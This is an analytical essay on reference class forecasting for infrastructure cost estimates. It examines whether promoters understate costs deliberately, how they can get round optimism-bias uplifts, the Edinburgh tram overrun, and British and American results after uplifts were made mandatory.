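A shortage of similar cases is a problem even when the method seems to work. Lordan-Perret and colleagues applied it to dismantling nuclear power stations, and the review counts their result as a success. They used Wilks' formula to calculate how confident a forecaster can be in a budget based on a limited record. With n past projects, the chance that the largest overrun is above the true 80th percentile is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 89% for ten projects. For the 95th percentile, ten projects give only 40%, and reaching 95% confidence takes 59.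 An approver who wants a budget that will almost never be exceeded therefore needs a far longer record than one who wants a P80.

A better forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan re-examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015. Applying reference class forecasting at the outset would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. They concluded that it would not have improved the portfolio's economic performance. The results depended on how narrowly the analysts defined a project's benefits, since leaving out a dam's wider benefits makes it easier to reject.

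### What hindcasts can show about motivated forecasts

None of the experiments described here gave forecasters much to gain from optimism. The students wanted to finish early, but they would not lose a grant by predicting a late finish. Experiments that do reward optimism are better evidence about forecasters' motives than about their accuracy.

Hindcasts are relevant to motive because many of the estimates in them came from promoters who wanted approval. When an uplift brings these estimates closer to the final cost, the result supports Kahneman and Lovallo's claim that the correction works whatever caused the error.

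Hindcasts are evidence that an uplift improves accuracy, but only for promoters who didn't know it was coming, because the researcher applied it to estimates already on file. They can't show whether promoters would have submitted the same figures to a ministry that had announced an uplift. When promoters have something to gain by adjusting their figures, a hindcast's accuracy is therefore best treated as the most an uplift can achieve. It is a fairer guide for honest forecasters.

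More of the hindcast's accuracy should carry over to new forecasts when the promoter supplies little of the estimate. The Turkish estimates made before design used floor area, which an approver can check as easily as the length of a rail line.

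## Whether promoters' optimism is deliberate

Hindcasts correct estimates that were too low, but project files rarely show whether the promoters knew they were too low. A promoter who sincerely expects a £420 million metro to cost £300 million submits the same figure as one who is lying. So does an honest promoter whose bid won because its estimate happened to be low. Researchers need evidence beyond the estimate itself to tell these cases apart.

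Researchers could look for admissions, or for private cost estimates higher than the published ones. They could also check whether published estimates fall when promoters have more to gain, and whether errors persist after honest forecasters would have learned from them. Some promoters come to believe their own pitch, which makes these tests harder to interpret because they are sincere even though their belief depends on what they stand to gain.

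| Evidence | Sincere optimist | Deliberate understater | Promoter who came to believe the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits knowing the figure was too low | No | Sometimes | No |
| Has a higher private figure | No | Often | Only in early drafts, if at all |
| Lowers the figure when more depends on approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the error despite experience | If results come late or rarely | Yes | Yes |

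Only the evidence in the first two rows can distinguish a promoter who is lying from one who has come to believe the pitch, and it is the hardest to collect. Flyvbjerg acknowledges in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that people who have deliberately distorted an estimate have legal, economic and moral reasons not to say so. In 2009 he knew of two studies in which researchers had persuaded forecasters to talk about it, Wachs's in the United States and his own in Britain.

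### What British planners and consultants admitted

Flyvbjerg and COWI conducted the British interviews for the 2004 guidance on uplifts, speaking to thirteen people involved in planning transport projects. One planner described a private figure that differed from the public one: "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner found it difficult to tell councillors and private partners, who knew that high costs reduced the chances of national funding, that a budget was too low.

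Other interviewees gave less clear-cut accounts. Several said that local authorities "play the game" by keeping budgets low and stressing benefits. A project manager first said that people certainly tried to make projects look as good as possible, then partly withdrew the remark: "I don't think it is very deliberate." In the manager's revised account, people did not sit around a table plotting to get money out of the government, but they knew that other authorities were competing for it and had not paid much attention to costs.

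Most interviewees blamed routine more than any intent to cheat, and the guidance calls it unfair to say that most local authorities had under-budgeted in a calculated way. But almost all the interviewees confirmed some deliberate element. They also said planners had been honestly surprised, because Britain had built few modern tram lines and planners hadn't known how much could go wrong.

Local promoters had little reason to find out what their projects were likely to cost. They generally didn't pay for them, and no major scheme that had passed the business case stage had ever been cancelled because of an overrun. According to the guidance, it was therefore rational to do a risk analysis good enough to win approval but not good enough to reveal the likely cost. A promoter who does this may never calculate a realistic figure, so an auditor might find no second budget in the files even if the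 promoter avoided the calculation deliberately.

It is also unclear how far anyone at the Department for Transport was deceived. The government had pledged about 25 new tram lines by 2010, and one consultant recalled "an incredible rush to see projects realised". A senior consultant said that the department's economists were tougher on proposals than its policy staff, who tended to want projects built whatever the overrun. If officials expected every bid to be low, they may hardly have been misled, though taxpayers had less reason to expect low bids.

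The interviews are good evidence that some planners knew their budgets were too low, but they can't show how common this was. Six of the thirteen interviewees worked for the Department for Transport, and most of the others were consultants or worked for other national bodies. Only one is listed as directing a local scheme, the Nottingham tram. Much of the evidence about what local authorities intended therefore came from the people who funded or advised them.

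Flyvbjerg later drew a stronger conclusion from the same interviews, writing in 2009 that the British and American studies "falsify the notion" that honest error or optimism bias causes underestimation where political pressure is high. The 2004 guidance had described its findings as preliminary observations or qualified hypotheses. Its account, in which routine, ignorance and some intent all contributed, fits the quotations better.

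### Comparing rail with road

If promoters exaggerate to win money, forecasts should be more inflated for rail, which competes for grants, than for roads, which usually rely on block grants. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast traffic with actual first-year traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. It also collected the causes that managers or researchers had given for the errors in a partly different set of 234 projects. The 2009 article by Flyvbjerg and colleagues reports how many of these errors were attributed to deliberate slanting.

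| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with forecast and actual traffic | 25 | 183 |
| Average actual traffic against forecast | 51% lower | 10% higher |
| Forecasts wrong by more than 20% | 84% | 50% |
| Projects with stated causes | 26 | 208 |
| "Deliberately slanted forecasts" stated as a main cause | 25% | 0% |

The rail figures exclude two German projects as statistical outliers. With them included, rail traffic was 40% below forecast on average, still a large error in promoters' favour. Road forecasts were often badly wrong, but nearly as many were too high as too low.

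The stated causes are weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests. A quarter of the 26 rail projects is only six or seven projects. The researchers questioned managers about only 16 of the 234 projects, and took the causes for the other 218 from ten earlier studies, one of them by Wachs. Some of those causes came from managers and some from researchers, and the data don't show which, so some of what look like managers' admissions may be researchers' accusations. A reader who treats this study as independent support for Wachs's interviews may also be counting his findings twice.

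The people who supplied the causes also had reputations to protect. A manager is more likely to blame poor data than to admit slanting a forecast, which would make the 25% figure too low. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors note that what people say they do often differs from what they do, and they call for research on revealed rather than stated causes. The most common stated cause for rail, uncertainty about where passengers would travel, may also hide political influence. They say that planners often adjusted that part of the model to fit policies meant to increase rail traffic. In such cases a forecast can describe what a government hopes will happen, and the planner may not think of it as a prediction.

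Rail and road also differ in ways unrelated to grants. Planners widening a busy road can start by counting the vehicles already using it, but planners of a city's first metro must guess how many people will give up their cars. Cities also build metros less often than roads, so planners have fewer chances to learn. Even honest forecasters would probably make larger errors on rail, but that alone doesn't explain why nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high.

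The incentive explanation does not easily account for road costs. Road traffic forecasts were not inflated, yet road projects in Flyvbjerg's cost data still overran by 20.4% on average. If funding roads through block grants removes the motive to exaggerate, something other than deceit must have caused that overrun. If it doesn't, the contrast between rail and road is weaker evidence about motive. Rail overran by 44.7%, so even if the two were otherwise alike, competition for grants would account for at most about 24 percentage points of the rail overrun.

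The Australian pattern is different. Terrill, Coates and Danks (2016), in *Cost overruns in Australian Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 542 completed projects and found that roads were no more likely than rail lines to overrun, but that their overruns were about 19% larger when they did. This could still fit the incentive explanation if Australian road promoters also compete for political favour. In the 2016 federal election, less than 15% of the money promised to large transport projects was for those whose business cases had a favourable review from Infrastructure Australia, the government's adviser. The incentive may come from how a government allocates money, whether for roads or rail.

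### Projects that politicians announce early

Politicians gain most from a low cost estimate when they promise a project to voters, so early promises offer another test of incentives. In *Cost overruns in transport infrastructure*, Terrill (2016) reported that 32% of Australian projects had a public price before the government formally committed money. These projects accounted for 74% of the value of all overruns over 15 years. The Forrest Highway in Western Australia and the Hunter Expressway in New South Wales each cost more than five times what politicians had first promised. A 2020 update by the Grattan Institute, where Terrill worked, again found that about a third of projects accounted for more than three-quarters of the overruns.

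Shares of total value can exaggerate the effect, because about a fifth of projects accounted for 90% of overruns by value. Terrill and colleagues also estimated the effect after allowing for each project's size, state and type.

| | Chance of an overrun | Size of the overrun, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Price announced before a budget commitment | 13 points higher | 14% larger |
| Commitment within 180 days of an election | No significant difference | 23% larger |

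The results for early announcement are significant only at the 10% level, so they could be due to chance. The evidence for the election effect is stronger, but only 37 projects received their commitment so close to an election. Project size is measured by cost when construction began, which already includes any earlier overrun, so controlling for size may hide part of the effect.

Early announcement also gives an overrun more time to become public. A road first priced in public when the budget is ready may have had an equally low estimate two years earlier that nobody published. This can't be the whole explanation, because according to slides presented by a co-author at the Grattan Institute, projects announced early had larger overruns at every stage, including construction.

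The politicians were not necessarily lying. A minister who promises a bypass for $200 million before anyone has written a business case may not have a better estimate. Terrill and colleagues think the probable cause is that politicians routinely disregard how undeveloped the estimates behind their election promises are. Like the British promoters who avoided a thorough risk analysis, the minister has a reason not to ask how reliable the estimate is.

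The minister also has little to fear from a low cost estimate. Two-thirds of the projects announced early were eventually built, and Terrill and colleagues found no significant evidence that rising costs made a government more likely to abandon a project at any stage. They also found that projects contracted during or after the global financial crisis were 21% less likely to overrun, and suggest that tighter budgets made departments take costs more seriously. By Flyvbjerg's reasoning, overruns should have become more likely, because promoters competing for scarcer money have more reason to understate costs. But contractors who were short of work may also have bid lower, so the finding doesn't settle whether promoters' optimism is deliberate.

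### Errors that persist without deceit

Flyvbjerg also argues that understatement is deliberate by ruling out other causes. He argues that honest or over-optimistic experts would have learned from their mistakes, which leaves strategic misrepresentation. This works only if he considered every possible cause, and he left out selection (projects with low estimates are more likely to be approved, even when the errors are honest) and self-persuasion (promoters can come to believe their own figures).

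Flyvbjerg's own traffic data include a large, repeated forecasting error that benefited no promoter. After the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, traffic in Denmark fell for the first time in decades, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the change were permanent. They kept those assumptions when traffic boomed in the 1980s, and the error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55% in about ten years, with actual traffic far above the forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to "assumption drag", the continued use of an assumption after the data have contradicted it. The Danish episode is much shorter than the 70-year record of cost overruns, but it weakens the claim that repeated error by experts must be intentional.

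### Promoters who come to believe their own pitch

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Heather MacDonald (1997) studied how wanting to finish early affects people's forecasts, in *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*. Canadian taxpayers who expected a refund, and so had a reason to file quickly, predicted earlier filing dates than other taxpayers did. They didn't file correspondingly earlier, so their predictions were more over-optimistic. In a laboratory study, offering participants money for finishing a task quickly made their predictions more optimistic without an equal gain in speed. Those offered money also thought more about their plans and less about their past experience.

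Nobody in these studies gained by misleading the researchers, so the optimism was probably sincere, yet it grew with the reward. This suggests that a response to incentives isn't proof of lying. Flyvbjerg cites the 1997 paper among the evidence for optimism bias, but objects that such experiments mostly involve simple tasks and people who aren't professionals.

The taxpayers also had no one to persuade, unlike a city bidding for a metro. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the effect of having someone to persuade. Participants took a demanding test, and the researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, everyone privately reported how well they thought they had done, and those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the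 rest. The researchers also gave participants imperfect feedback that happened to raise or lower their confidence, and higher confidence made them more persuasive.

Promoters of a metro usually chose to support it, so their belief in it may have come before the job. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) avoided this problem by studying international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Before the debate started, debaters told to argue for a motion had already become more favourable to it than those told to argue against it. The gap appeared in their attitudes, in their confidence that their side was right, and in their answers to factual questions, which the researchers paid them to answer accurately.

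The experiments can't show how large the effect is in a transport department, because debaters prepare for minutes while promoters prepare for years. But they make it plausible that engineers could lower an estimate in good faith. A city's engineers might first price a metro at £420 million, then learn that the ministry is unlikely to fund anything above £350 million. They look for savings and find a shorter tunnel, cheaper signals and a faster schedule, each of which somebody can defend. They stop looking when the estimate reaches £345 million. Had that been their first estimate, they would not have searched as hard for omitted costs. An auditor who found the early draft might take it for the real budget and the final figure for a lie, though the engineers believe the savings are real.

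If confidence makes people persuasive, an approver can learn little about a forecast from a promoter's evident sincerity, and organisations that choose their best presenters to make the case may favour people who have convinced themselves. Penalties for deception would not deter such people, because they believe what they say. Rewards for accuracy might work better, although the debaters' answers stayed biased when they were paid to be right. Those payments were small compared with what a city gains from a metro or what a forecaster could lose in a lawsuit.

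Self-persuasion also affects whether people accept figures about other projects. In the 1997 laboratory study, the incentive drew people's attention away from past experience, the information the outside view supplies. In Buehler's tutorial experiment, students recalled their past work and still predicted early finishes, which suggests that showing people the record may not be enough to correct their forecasts. A promoter who believes in the metro can study 46 rail overruns and still sincerely argue that this project is different.

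The debating study suggests that an approver should ask for the outside view early. Its participants' views had already shifted while they were preparing, so a team that writes its business case before comparing its project with others will read the comparison as advocates. An approver could have someone else compile the reference class before the team starts writing, and have the team agree at that point which projects are comparable. The team will find it harder to dismiss a reference class that it accepted before knowing how the figures would affect its bid.

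In his 2003 letter, Flyvbjerg expected executives who fool themselves to welcome the outside view and those who falsify figures to resist it. The evidence on self-persuasion suggests that the first group may resist it too. Some people in the second group may welcome it, provided it also applies to their rivals. In the 2004 interviews, several people were frustrated that the rules of the game pushed them into behaviour they disapproved of. According to the guidance, tougher rules might come as a relief to local authorities that were tired of competing on costs they knew were unrealistic.

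## How a promoter can get round the correction

Once a ministry announces its uplift, a promoter can work out which estimate will win approval after the uplift is added, and submit that one. A promoter can also leave the estimate alone and argue for a smaller uplift. British rules allowed this, and the promoter of the Edinburgh tram did it.

### Lowering the base estimate

Suppose a ministry adds 40% to every base estimate and funds any metro that then comes to £500 million or less. The highest base estimate that passes is £357 million. Four cities apply, two with metros that will really cost £450 million and two with metros that will cost £600 million. The ministry would like to fund the first two and refuse the others.

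| Promoter | Real cost | Base estimate | After 40% uplift | Ministry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimist | £450m | £321m | £450m | Funds it |
| Sincere optimist | £600m | £429m | £600m | Refuses it |
| Strategic promoter | £600m | £357m | £500m | Funds it, wrongly |
| Accurate promoter | £450m | £450m | £630m | Refuses it, wrongly |

The uplift sorts the sincere optimists correctly because both understated their costs by the proportion the ministry assumed. The strategic promoter can get past the uplift just by submitting an estimate 17% below a sincere optimist's for the same metro. Trimming quantities, unit prices and overheads by 6% each would be enough, and a reviewer might find nothing unreasonable in any of the three.

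The accurate promoter loses despite having a good project and the best estimate of the four. A city building its first metro has no track record to justify a smaller uplift. It can instead knowingly submit a false estimate of £321 million and let the uplift bring the total back to £450 million. The rule therefore gives even honest cities a reason to understate their costs.

Cantarelli and colleagues expect promoters to get round the correction by lowering their estimates beforehand, so that the corrected total is the one they wanted. They draw on the management writers Goldratt and Graham, who argued that people do this when they know someone will inflate their figures.

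### How shading raises the next uplift

The strategic city's metro costs £600 million against a base estimate of £357 million, an overrun of 68%. When the ministry adds the project to the reference class, the next uplift rises. If every project in the new class were strategic in this way, the uplift would rise to 68%, and the next strategic promoter would submit a base estimate of £298 million.

| Round | Uplift | Strategic estimate for a £600m metro | Overrun entering the record | Sincere optimist's £450m metro after uplift |
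|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | £357m | 68% | £450m |
| 2 | 68% | £298m | 102% | £540m |
| 3 | 102% | £248m | 142% | £648m |

Raising the uplift never eliminates the overrun, because strategic promoters lower their base estimates to keep the total at £500 million. They exceed their final budgets by 20% in every round, so a ministry that looks only at budgets will see a steady, moderate overrun while the base estimates no longer reflect costs. From the second round, the ministry also rejects the sincere optimist's £450 million metro.

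A real reference class would mix strategic and sincere projects, so the effect would be slower. If one project in five were strategic and the rest overran by 40%, the average overrun would be about 46%. Using that average as the uplift would raise the sincere optimist's £321 million to £468 million, which would still pass. A P50 uplift is a median, so in this example it would stay at 40% until strategic projects made up half the class. That would protect sincere optimists, but strategic promoters could keep getting round it.

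The city with the accurate forecast would have added a project with no overrun to the reference class, but the ministry refused its metro.

Cantarelli and colleagues consider the objection that shading works only once, because the shaded project then joins the reference class and is used to correct the next forecast. They reply that repeated cycles of adjusted estimates would do little to improve accuracy. The table supports them, provided promoters respond to each new uplift.

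### When shading fails

A promoter can lower only the estimates it controls. If a ministry estimates the cost of a metro itself, a city that would understate the cost to win approval can do almost nothing to lower the estimate.

Auditing the promoter's estimate protects the ministry less completely. Suppose the auditors can detect any base estimate more than 10% below what a typical promoter would submit. The strategic city can then submit no less than £386 million for its £600 million metro without being caught. The uplift raises that to £540 million, and the ministry refuses it. The promoter of a £550 million metro would still win approval, because it needs to cut its estimate by only 9%. Even an imperfect audit therefore confines mistaken approvals to projects near the threshold.

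Shading is also less attractive if the city has to pay the missing £100 million itself. It makes sense when the promoter expects the ministry to cover the overrun rather than abandon a half-built metro.

Researchers have argued that promoters shade their estimates in response to uplifts, but have rarely observed them doing so. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several works for the point, including two from 2024. *Risk and Uncertainty in the Cost Contingency of Transport Projects* (Love, Ika and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways of setting a contingency and criticises reference class forecasting as biased. *Unrealistic Project Goals* (Asadabadi and Zwikael, 2024) proposes a different way to correct exaggerated forecasts and applies it to one light rail project. It deals with inflated benefits, not understated costs. Both works are arguments about method, so they are better evidence that promoters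 could shade their estimates than that they do.

Asadabadi and Zwikael's proposal addresses the weakness in the example. It would correct each benefit target by its own measured gap from a more realistic figure, instead of applying one percentage to everything. The same approach to costs would leave the accurate city's estimate unchanged and correct the strategic city's. But the ministry would need a realistic figure for each project, and would then have little need for the promoter's estimate.

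The closest thing to direct observation is Themsen's *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (2019), which followed a Danish public project costing several billion kroner. Taking the outside view there didn't overcome people's biases or produce an accurate estimate. Themsen concluded that every estimate comes from a network of people and tools with biases of their own. The study covers only one project and doesn't show that anyone lowered a base estimate to offset an uplift.

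### Arguing for a smaller uplift

A promoter who can't or won't lower the estimate can argue for a smaller percentage uplift instead. Approvers may be open to this, because a full uplift is hard to accept. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that many officials could persuade a funder to raise a finished $1 billion estimate to $1.68 billion, as a P90 uplift for rail would require, and they expect some negotiation.

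The sincere optimist's metro will cost £600 million, but its £429 million estimate passes if the uplift falls below 17%. The promoter can lower the uplift that far in several ways without changing any costs.

| What the ministry accepts | Uplift | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | £600m |
| Only the 18 British rail projects are comparable | 12% | £480m |
| The metro is unique, so a 10% contingency will do | 10% | £471m |
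| The promoter has dealt with 60% of the risks | 16% | £497m |
| The design is advanced, so priced risks of 8% and a 6% uplift will do | 14% | £491m |

A promoter can choose a flattering reference class. The 12% is the median overrun of the British rail projects in the Department for Transport's 2020 update, so they could defend it with real data and a sensible-sounding reason. Small classes are also likely to miss the worst outcomes. Cantarelli and colleagues ask how much the result would vary if different managers chose a class from the same records, but leave the question to future research.

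A promoter can accept the record of past projects but claim that it doesn't apply because this project is unique. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) studied 219 projects and found that the more unique people thought a project was, the worse it tended to perform. Unusual projects may be harder, so the result doesn't show that the claim was an excuse. Either way, it gives an approver no reason to reduce the uplift for a project that its managers consider unique, and if anything it supports a larger one.

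A promoter can reduce the correction by claiming that the project's risks are under control. Mott MacDonald's 2002 study for the Treasury gave each type of project a maximum uplift and divided it among 13 causes. Promoters could deduct the share for any cause they had managed, provided they had "clear and tangible evidence". For unusual civil engineering projects the maximum was 66%, and an inadequate business case accounted for 35% of that. A promoter who convinced the approver that its business case was sound could therefore take about 23 percentage points off the uplift.

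Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, argue that deductions for managing risks deserve suspicion because nobody can test them until construction begins. Cantarelli and colleagues add that there is no statistical rule for how many risks a promoter must tackle or how large a deduction each one justifies. Deductions can also count good management twice. Promoters of past projects managed risks too, so the recorded overruns already reflect their efforts. A deduction is justified only if the promoter manages risks better than they did.

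A promoter can reduce the correction by moving a project to a later stage. Under British guidance, the uplift for rail projects falls from 66% when planners first define the project to 40% when they choose between options and 6% at detailed design. In the last two stages the promoter also adds the average cost of the risks it has identified. The lower uplift makes sense if the base estimate has grown to include what the design work revealed. If it hasn't, the total falls from £600 million to £491 million only because the project has moved to the next stage.

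Flyvbjerg and Budzier think the 6% is too low even for promoters who follow the rules. Flyvbjerg measured the 2004 overruns from the final decision to build, but the department applied the resulting 40% to the earlier outline business case. For the final business case, it used the much smaller figure from Mott MacDonald's study.

### The Edinburgh tram

In its 2004 review of Edinburgh's second tram line, Arup estimated the cost at £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. The promoter, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), had estimated about £320 million from the same £255 million base. Arup also suggested considering another £46 million for replacing equipment and covering weak revenue. Flyvbjerg reports that Arup checked whether TIE had controlled its risks well enough to justify an unusually small uplift, and found the justification weak.

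TIE later reorganised the two planned lines into phases. Phase 1a would run from the airport through the city to Newhaven, on the coast. As expert witnesses for the public inquiry, Flyvbjerg and Budzier traced how Phase 1a's cost estimate and overrun allowance changed. The base figures here for 2005, 2006 and 2008 are calculated from the totals and allowances they give.

| Year | Total | Allowance | Share of base | Base estimate |
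|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484m | Risk and optimism bias | 24% | £390m |
| 2006 | £500m | Risk only, at P90 | 12% | £446m |
| 2007 | £498m | Risk only, at P90 | 11% | £449m |
| 2008, at contract | £512m | Risk only, at P80 | 6.5% | £481m |

The base estimate rose by about £91 million in three years, while the total rose by only £28 million. A shrinking allowance absorbed most of the difference. An appraisal from December 2006 confirms part of this reduction, from 16% to 12%, because costs had risen during work on the business case. The total stayed close to the £500 million the Scottish Government had offered, although that doesn't prove anyone was aiming for it.

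TIE reached its 24% uplift by choosing a favourable class and then claiming to have reduced the risks. In 2005 it classified the tram as standard civil engineering, which had a maximum uplift of 44%, instead of non-standard, which had a maximum of 66%. Mott MacDonald's standard class consisted of three road schemes. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance had data on 46 rail projects, but TIE didn't use it. The planners then cut the 44% to 24%, citing "progress to varying degrees" in managing 237 identified risks. They claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within the available funding, but the rail data implied a 20% chance of exceeding it.

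In 2006, after consulting Transport Scotland, the Scottish Government's transport agency, TIE dropped the optimism bias uplift altogether. Instead it budgeted for risk at P90, a higher percentile than the P80 that the department's guidance treated as conservative. But TIE's P90 was an inside view, because it came from a simulation of the risks TIE had listed, with probabilities and costs that its own experts had judged. The simulation gave a 10% chance that the overrun would exceed about 15% of construction costs. In the 2004 data on how rail projects had turned out, the P90 overrun was 68%.

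TIE justified the switch by arguing that its P90 allowance was larger than the official allowance, which was the average cost of identified risks plus a 6% uplift. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this with TIE's own analysis from December 2007, which also covered a second phase. The average cost of identified risks was £38.6 million and the uplift would have added £34 million, for a total of £72.6 million. TIE's P90 allowance was £51.6 million, which was £21 million less.

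TIE also argued that its contracts would pass the risks to private firms, and expected optimism bias to be near zero by the time it signed them. But Mott MacDonald had attributed only 2% of the uplift to procurement. Transport Scotland, the funder, told TIE that a 12% allowance seemed optimistic for a rail project. TIE, the council and another council transport company replied that their way of buying the tram gave it a different risk profile, and Transport Scotland let the allowance stand.

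Applying the 2004 rail uplifts to the 2007 base estimate would have given £629 million at P50 and £705 million at P80, both above the £545 million of funding available. Flyvbjerg was judging the project by uplifts he had helped to create, but the inquiry also faulted TIE's treatment of optimism.

TIE had planned to open the line in 2011, but according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, it opened in 2014 and ran only as far as York Place, in the city centre. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* puts the best estimate of the shortened line's cost at £835.7 million. With the later extension to Newhaven, the inquiry expected the whole route to cost more than £1,043 million, nearly double the £545 million budget.

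The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Lord Hardie, published his report in September 2023. The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry the recommendations* (2023) reports that he held TIE, the council and Scottish ministers principally responsible and put most of the blame on TIE. He found that TIE had underestimated the cost because it had not followed the guidance on optimism bias in successive versions of the business case. The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany avoidable failures* reports that he also found that TIE had failed to report progress accurately and that council officials had failed to monitor it.

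Flyvbjerg and Budzier were less critical in 2018. They thought TIE's approach resembled that of comparable projects at the time, and that its risk team hadn't fully understood optimism bias. Both accounts could be true, since a team can break a rule it misunderstands. But IBTimes UK's *Edinburgh Tram Report Speaks of 'Poor Management And Abdication Of Responsibility'* reports that Hardie also called for civil and criminal sanctions against people who knowingly give councillors false information, so he evidently saw deliberate deception as a danger too.

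The case is good evidence for three of the ways round the correction. TIE chose a favourable reference class, claimed credit for risks it had yet to overcome and argued that optimism would disappear by a later stage. The case is not evidence of shading the base estimate, because TIE's base estimate went up. The allowance fell because the approver let TIE calculate it.

The Edinburgh tram now belongs in any reference class for light rail, but the size of its overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Its final cost of £835.7 million, not adjusted for inflation, was 86% above the 2007 base estimate, 63% above the 2008 contract budget and 53% above the available funding, and the line built was shorter than the one those sums were meant to cover. The final cost can also be understated. The inquiry warned against leaving incidental spending out of the cost of the Newhaven extension,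 which would make the recorded overrun too small and reduce the uplift applied to the next promoter's project.

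## What happened where governments required the correction

The promoter of Edinburgh's tram line avoided the British uplift, but one project is not enough to judge whether the rule worked in general. Britain has the longest record, because the Treasury made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Denmark soon did the same for transport, while Australia, Germany, Norway and several other countries have used the method on individual projects. The American Planning Association recommended it in 2005, but American planners have been slow to adopt it.

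Park used this difference to test the method. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the rule to 5% after it, and British projects met their budgets more often than American ones. Park concluded that Kahneman was right and that the outside view corrects deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism. The promoters in Park's British sample knew that an uplift was coming, unlike those in hindcasts.

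### Why the Treasury introduced the rule

Before 2003, the Treasury allowed for risk partly by adding a margin to its discount rate, which reduces the weight of money due in later years. At the old rate of 6%, a cost of £100 million due in ten years counted as only £56 million. The margin therefore made later costs look smaller, which favoured projects that postponed their spending. The Treasury wanted a separate correction for optimism, so it needed to know how optimistic past estimates had been.

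The UK Treasury commissioned Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). The consultants looked at 80 projects from the previous 20 years, each costing more than £40 million in 2001 prices, and found enough information on 50. On average, these cost 38% more than estimated. The average overrun was 47% for conventionally funded projects and 1% for private finance projects, in which a company raises the money and the government pays it for the service over several decades.

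Mott MacDonald mostly blamed business cases that had failed to define what the projects had to include. On several occasions it also found costs "aimed at the figure necessary to obtain approval". The consultants thought the temptation to do this was strongest for politically important projects, because promoters expected the government to keep paying once work had begun.

The Treasury turned the results into standard uplifts. In its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, it told departments to use them "in the absence of more robust evidence", so departments could substitute their own figures. The Department for Transport replaced them with Flyvbjerg's uplifts in 2004, and later commissioned Oxford Global Projects to update Flyvbjerg's figures. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues then reviewed the consultancy's work for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021).

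### The British and American results

Park collected 39 British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that were finished before 2019. Each cost more than $100 million, and 35 of them were roads. Park compared them with 68 American projects of the same size and period, 59 of them roads. The American estimators used Monte Carlo simulation, an inside-view method.

The two governments also aimed for different levels of certainty, P50 for British budgets and P70 for American ones. To compare them, Park calculated what the British results would have been with P70 budgets. A negative overrun in the table means that a project cost less than its budget.

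| | British, actual P50 budgets | British, recalculated at P70 | American, actual P70 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 39 | 68 |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | −4.7% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | −13.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard deviation | 39.7 | 35.8 | 27.2 |
| Lowest and highest | −58%, 176% | −63%, 150% | −33%, 127% |
| Finished within budget | 62% | Not given | 53% |

Park says that 24 of 39 British projects (62%) met their budgets, against a target of 50%, while 36 of 68 American projects (53%) did, against a target of 70%. The American shortfall is the firmer result. If the true chance of meeting a budget were 70%, only about two samples in a thousand would do as badly. The British excess could easily be luck, since about one sample in ten would do at least as well if the true chance were 50%. Even if it weren't luck, it wouldn't be a success, because a P50 budget that 62%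 of projects can meet is larger than intended.

The British uplifts still did well, since the share was close to the target or a little above it. The American record also gives reason for caution about inside-view estimates of risk, because a budget that should have been enough for seven projects in ten was enough for about five.

### How much of the fall from 38% to 5% the rule explains

American projects overran by an average of 8% without using the method. That is almost as far below 38% as the British figure, so something other than the method probably explains most of the fall in Britain. The most likely explanation is that Park and Mott MacDonald measured overruns from different points.

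Mott MacDonald compared the final cost of conventionally funded projects with the estimate in the strategic or outline business case, before detailed design, and removed contingency from the estimate where it could. Park started from the budget at construction approval, when engineers had finished the design, and left contingency in. Both choices make Park's overruns smaller. Park acknowledges that much cost growth happens during planning and is missing from the data.

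Mott MacDonald's report contains several other measures of British overruns before the rule, some from its own data and some from Treasury records.

| Projects | Estimate taken from | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Mott MacDonald's sample | Mainly strategic or outline business case | 38% |
| Mott MacDonald's sample | Contract award | 21% |
| Treasury sample of projects averaging over £100 million | Full business case | 37% |
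| Treasury procurement returns, 1990–91 | Approval | 38% |
| Treasury procurement returns, 1994–95 | Approval | 12% |
| Park's British sample | Construction approval, with contingency | 5% |

Measuring from contract award instead of the business case removes about half of the apparent fall. A few very bad projects also raise the earlier average. The median overrun in Mott MacDonald's sample was 19%, half the mean, and the shiplift at the Faslane naval base overran by 214%. Comparing medians gives a fall from 19% to −5%, which is still substantial but is 24 points instead of 33.

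The Treasury's procurement returns suggest that overruns were falling long before the rule, from 38% to 12% in four years. Mott MacDonald attributed the improvement it saw to better risk management and more careful definition of projects. Given the spread in Park's data, the true average British overrun after 2003 could plausibly lie between about −8% and 18%. That range excludes 38% but includes 12%, so the rule may have added little to an existing trend. However, the projects in the procurement returns were much smaller, at £10.9 million on average, and some may have been unfinished when departments reported them.

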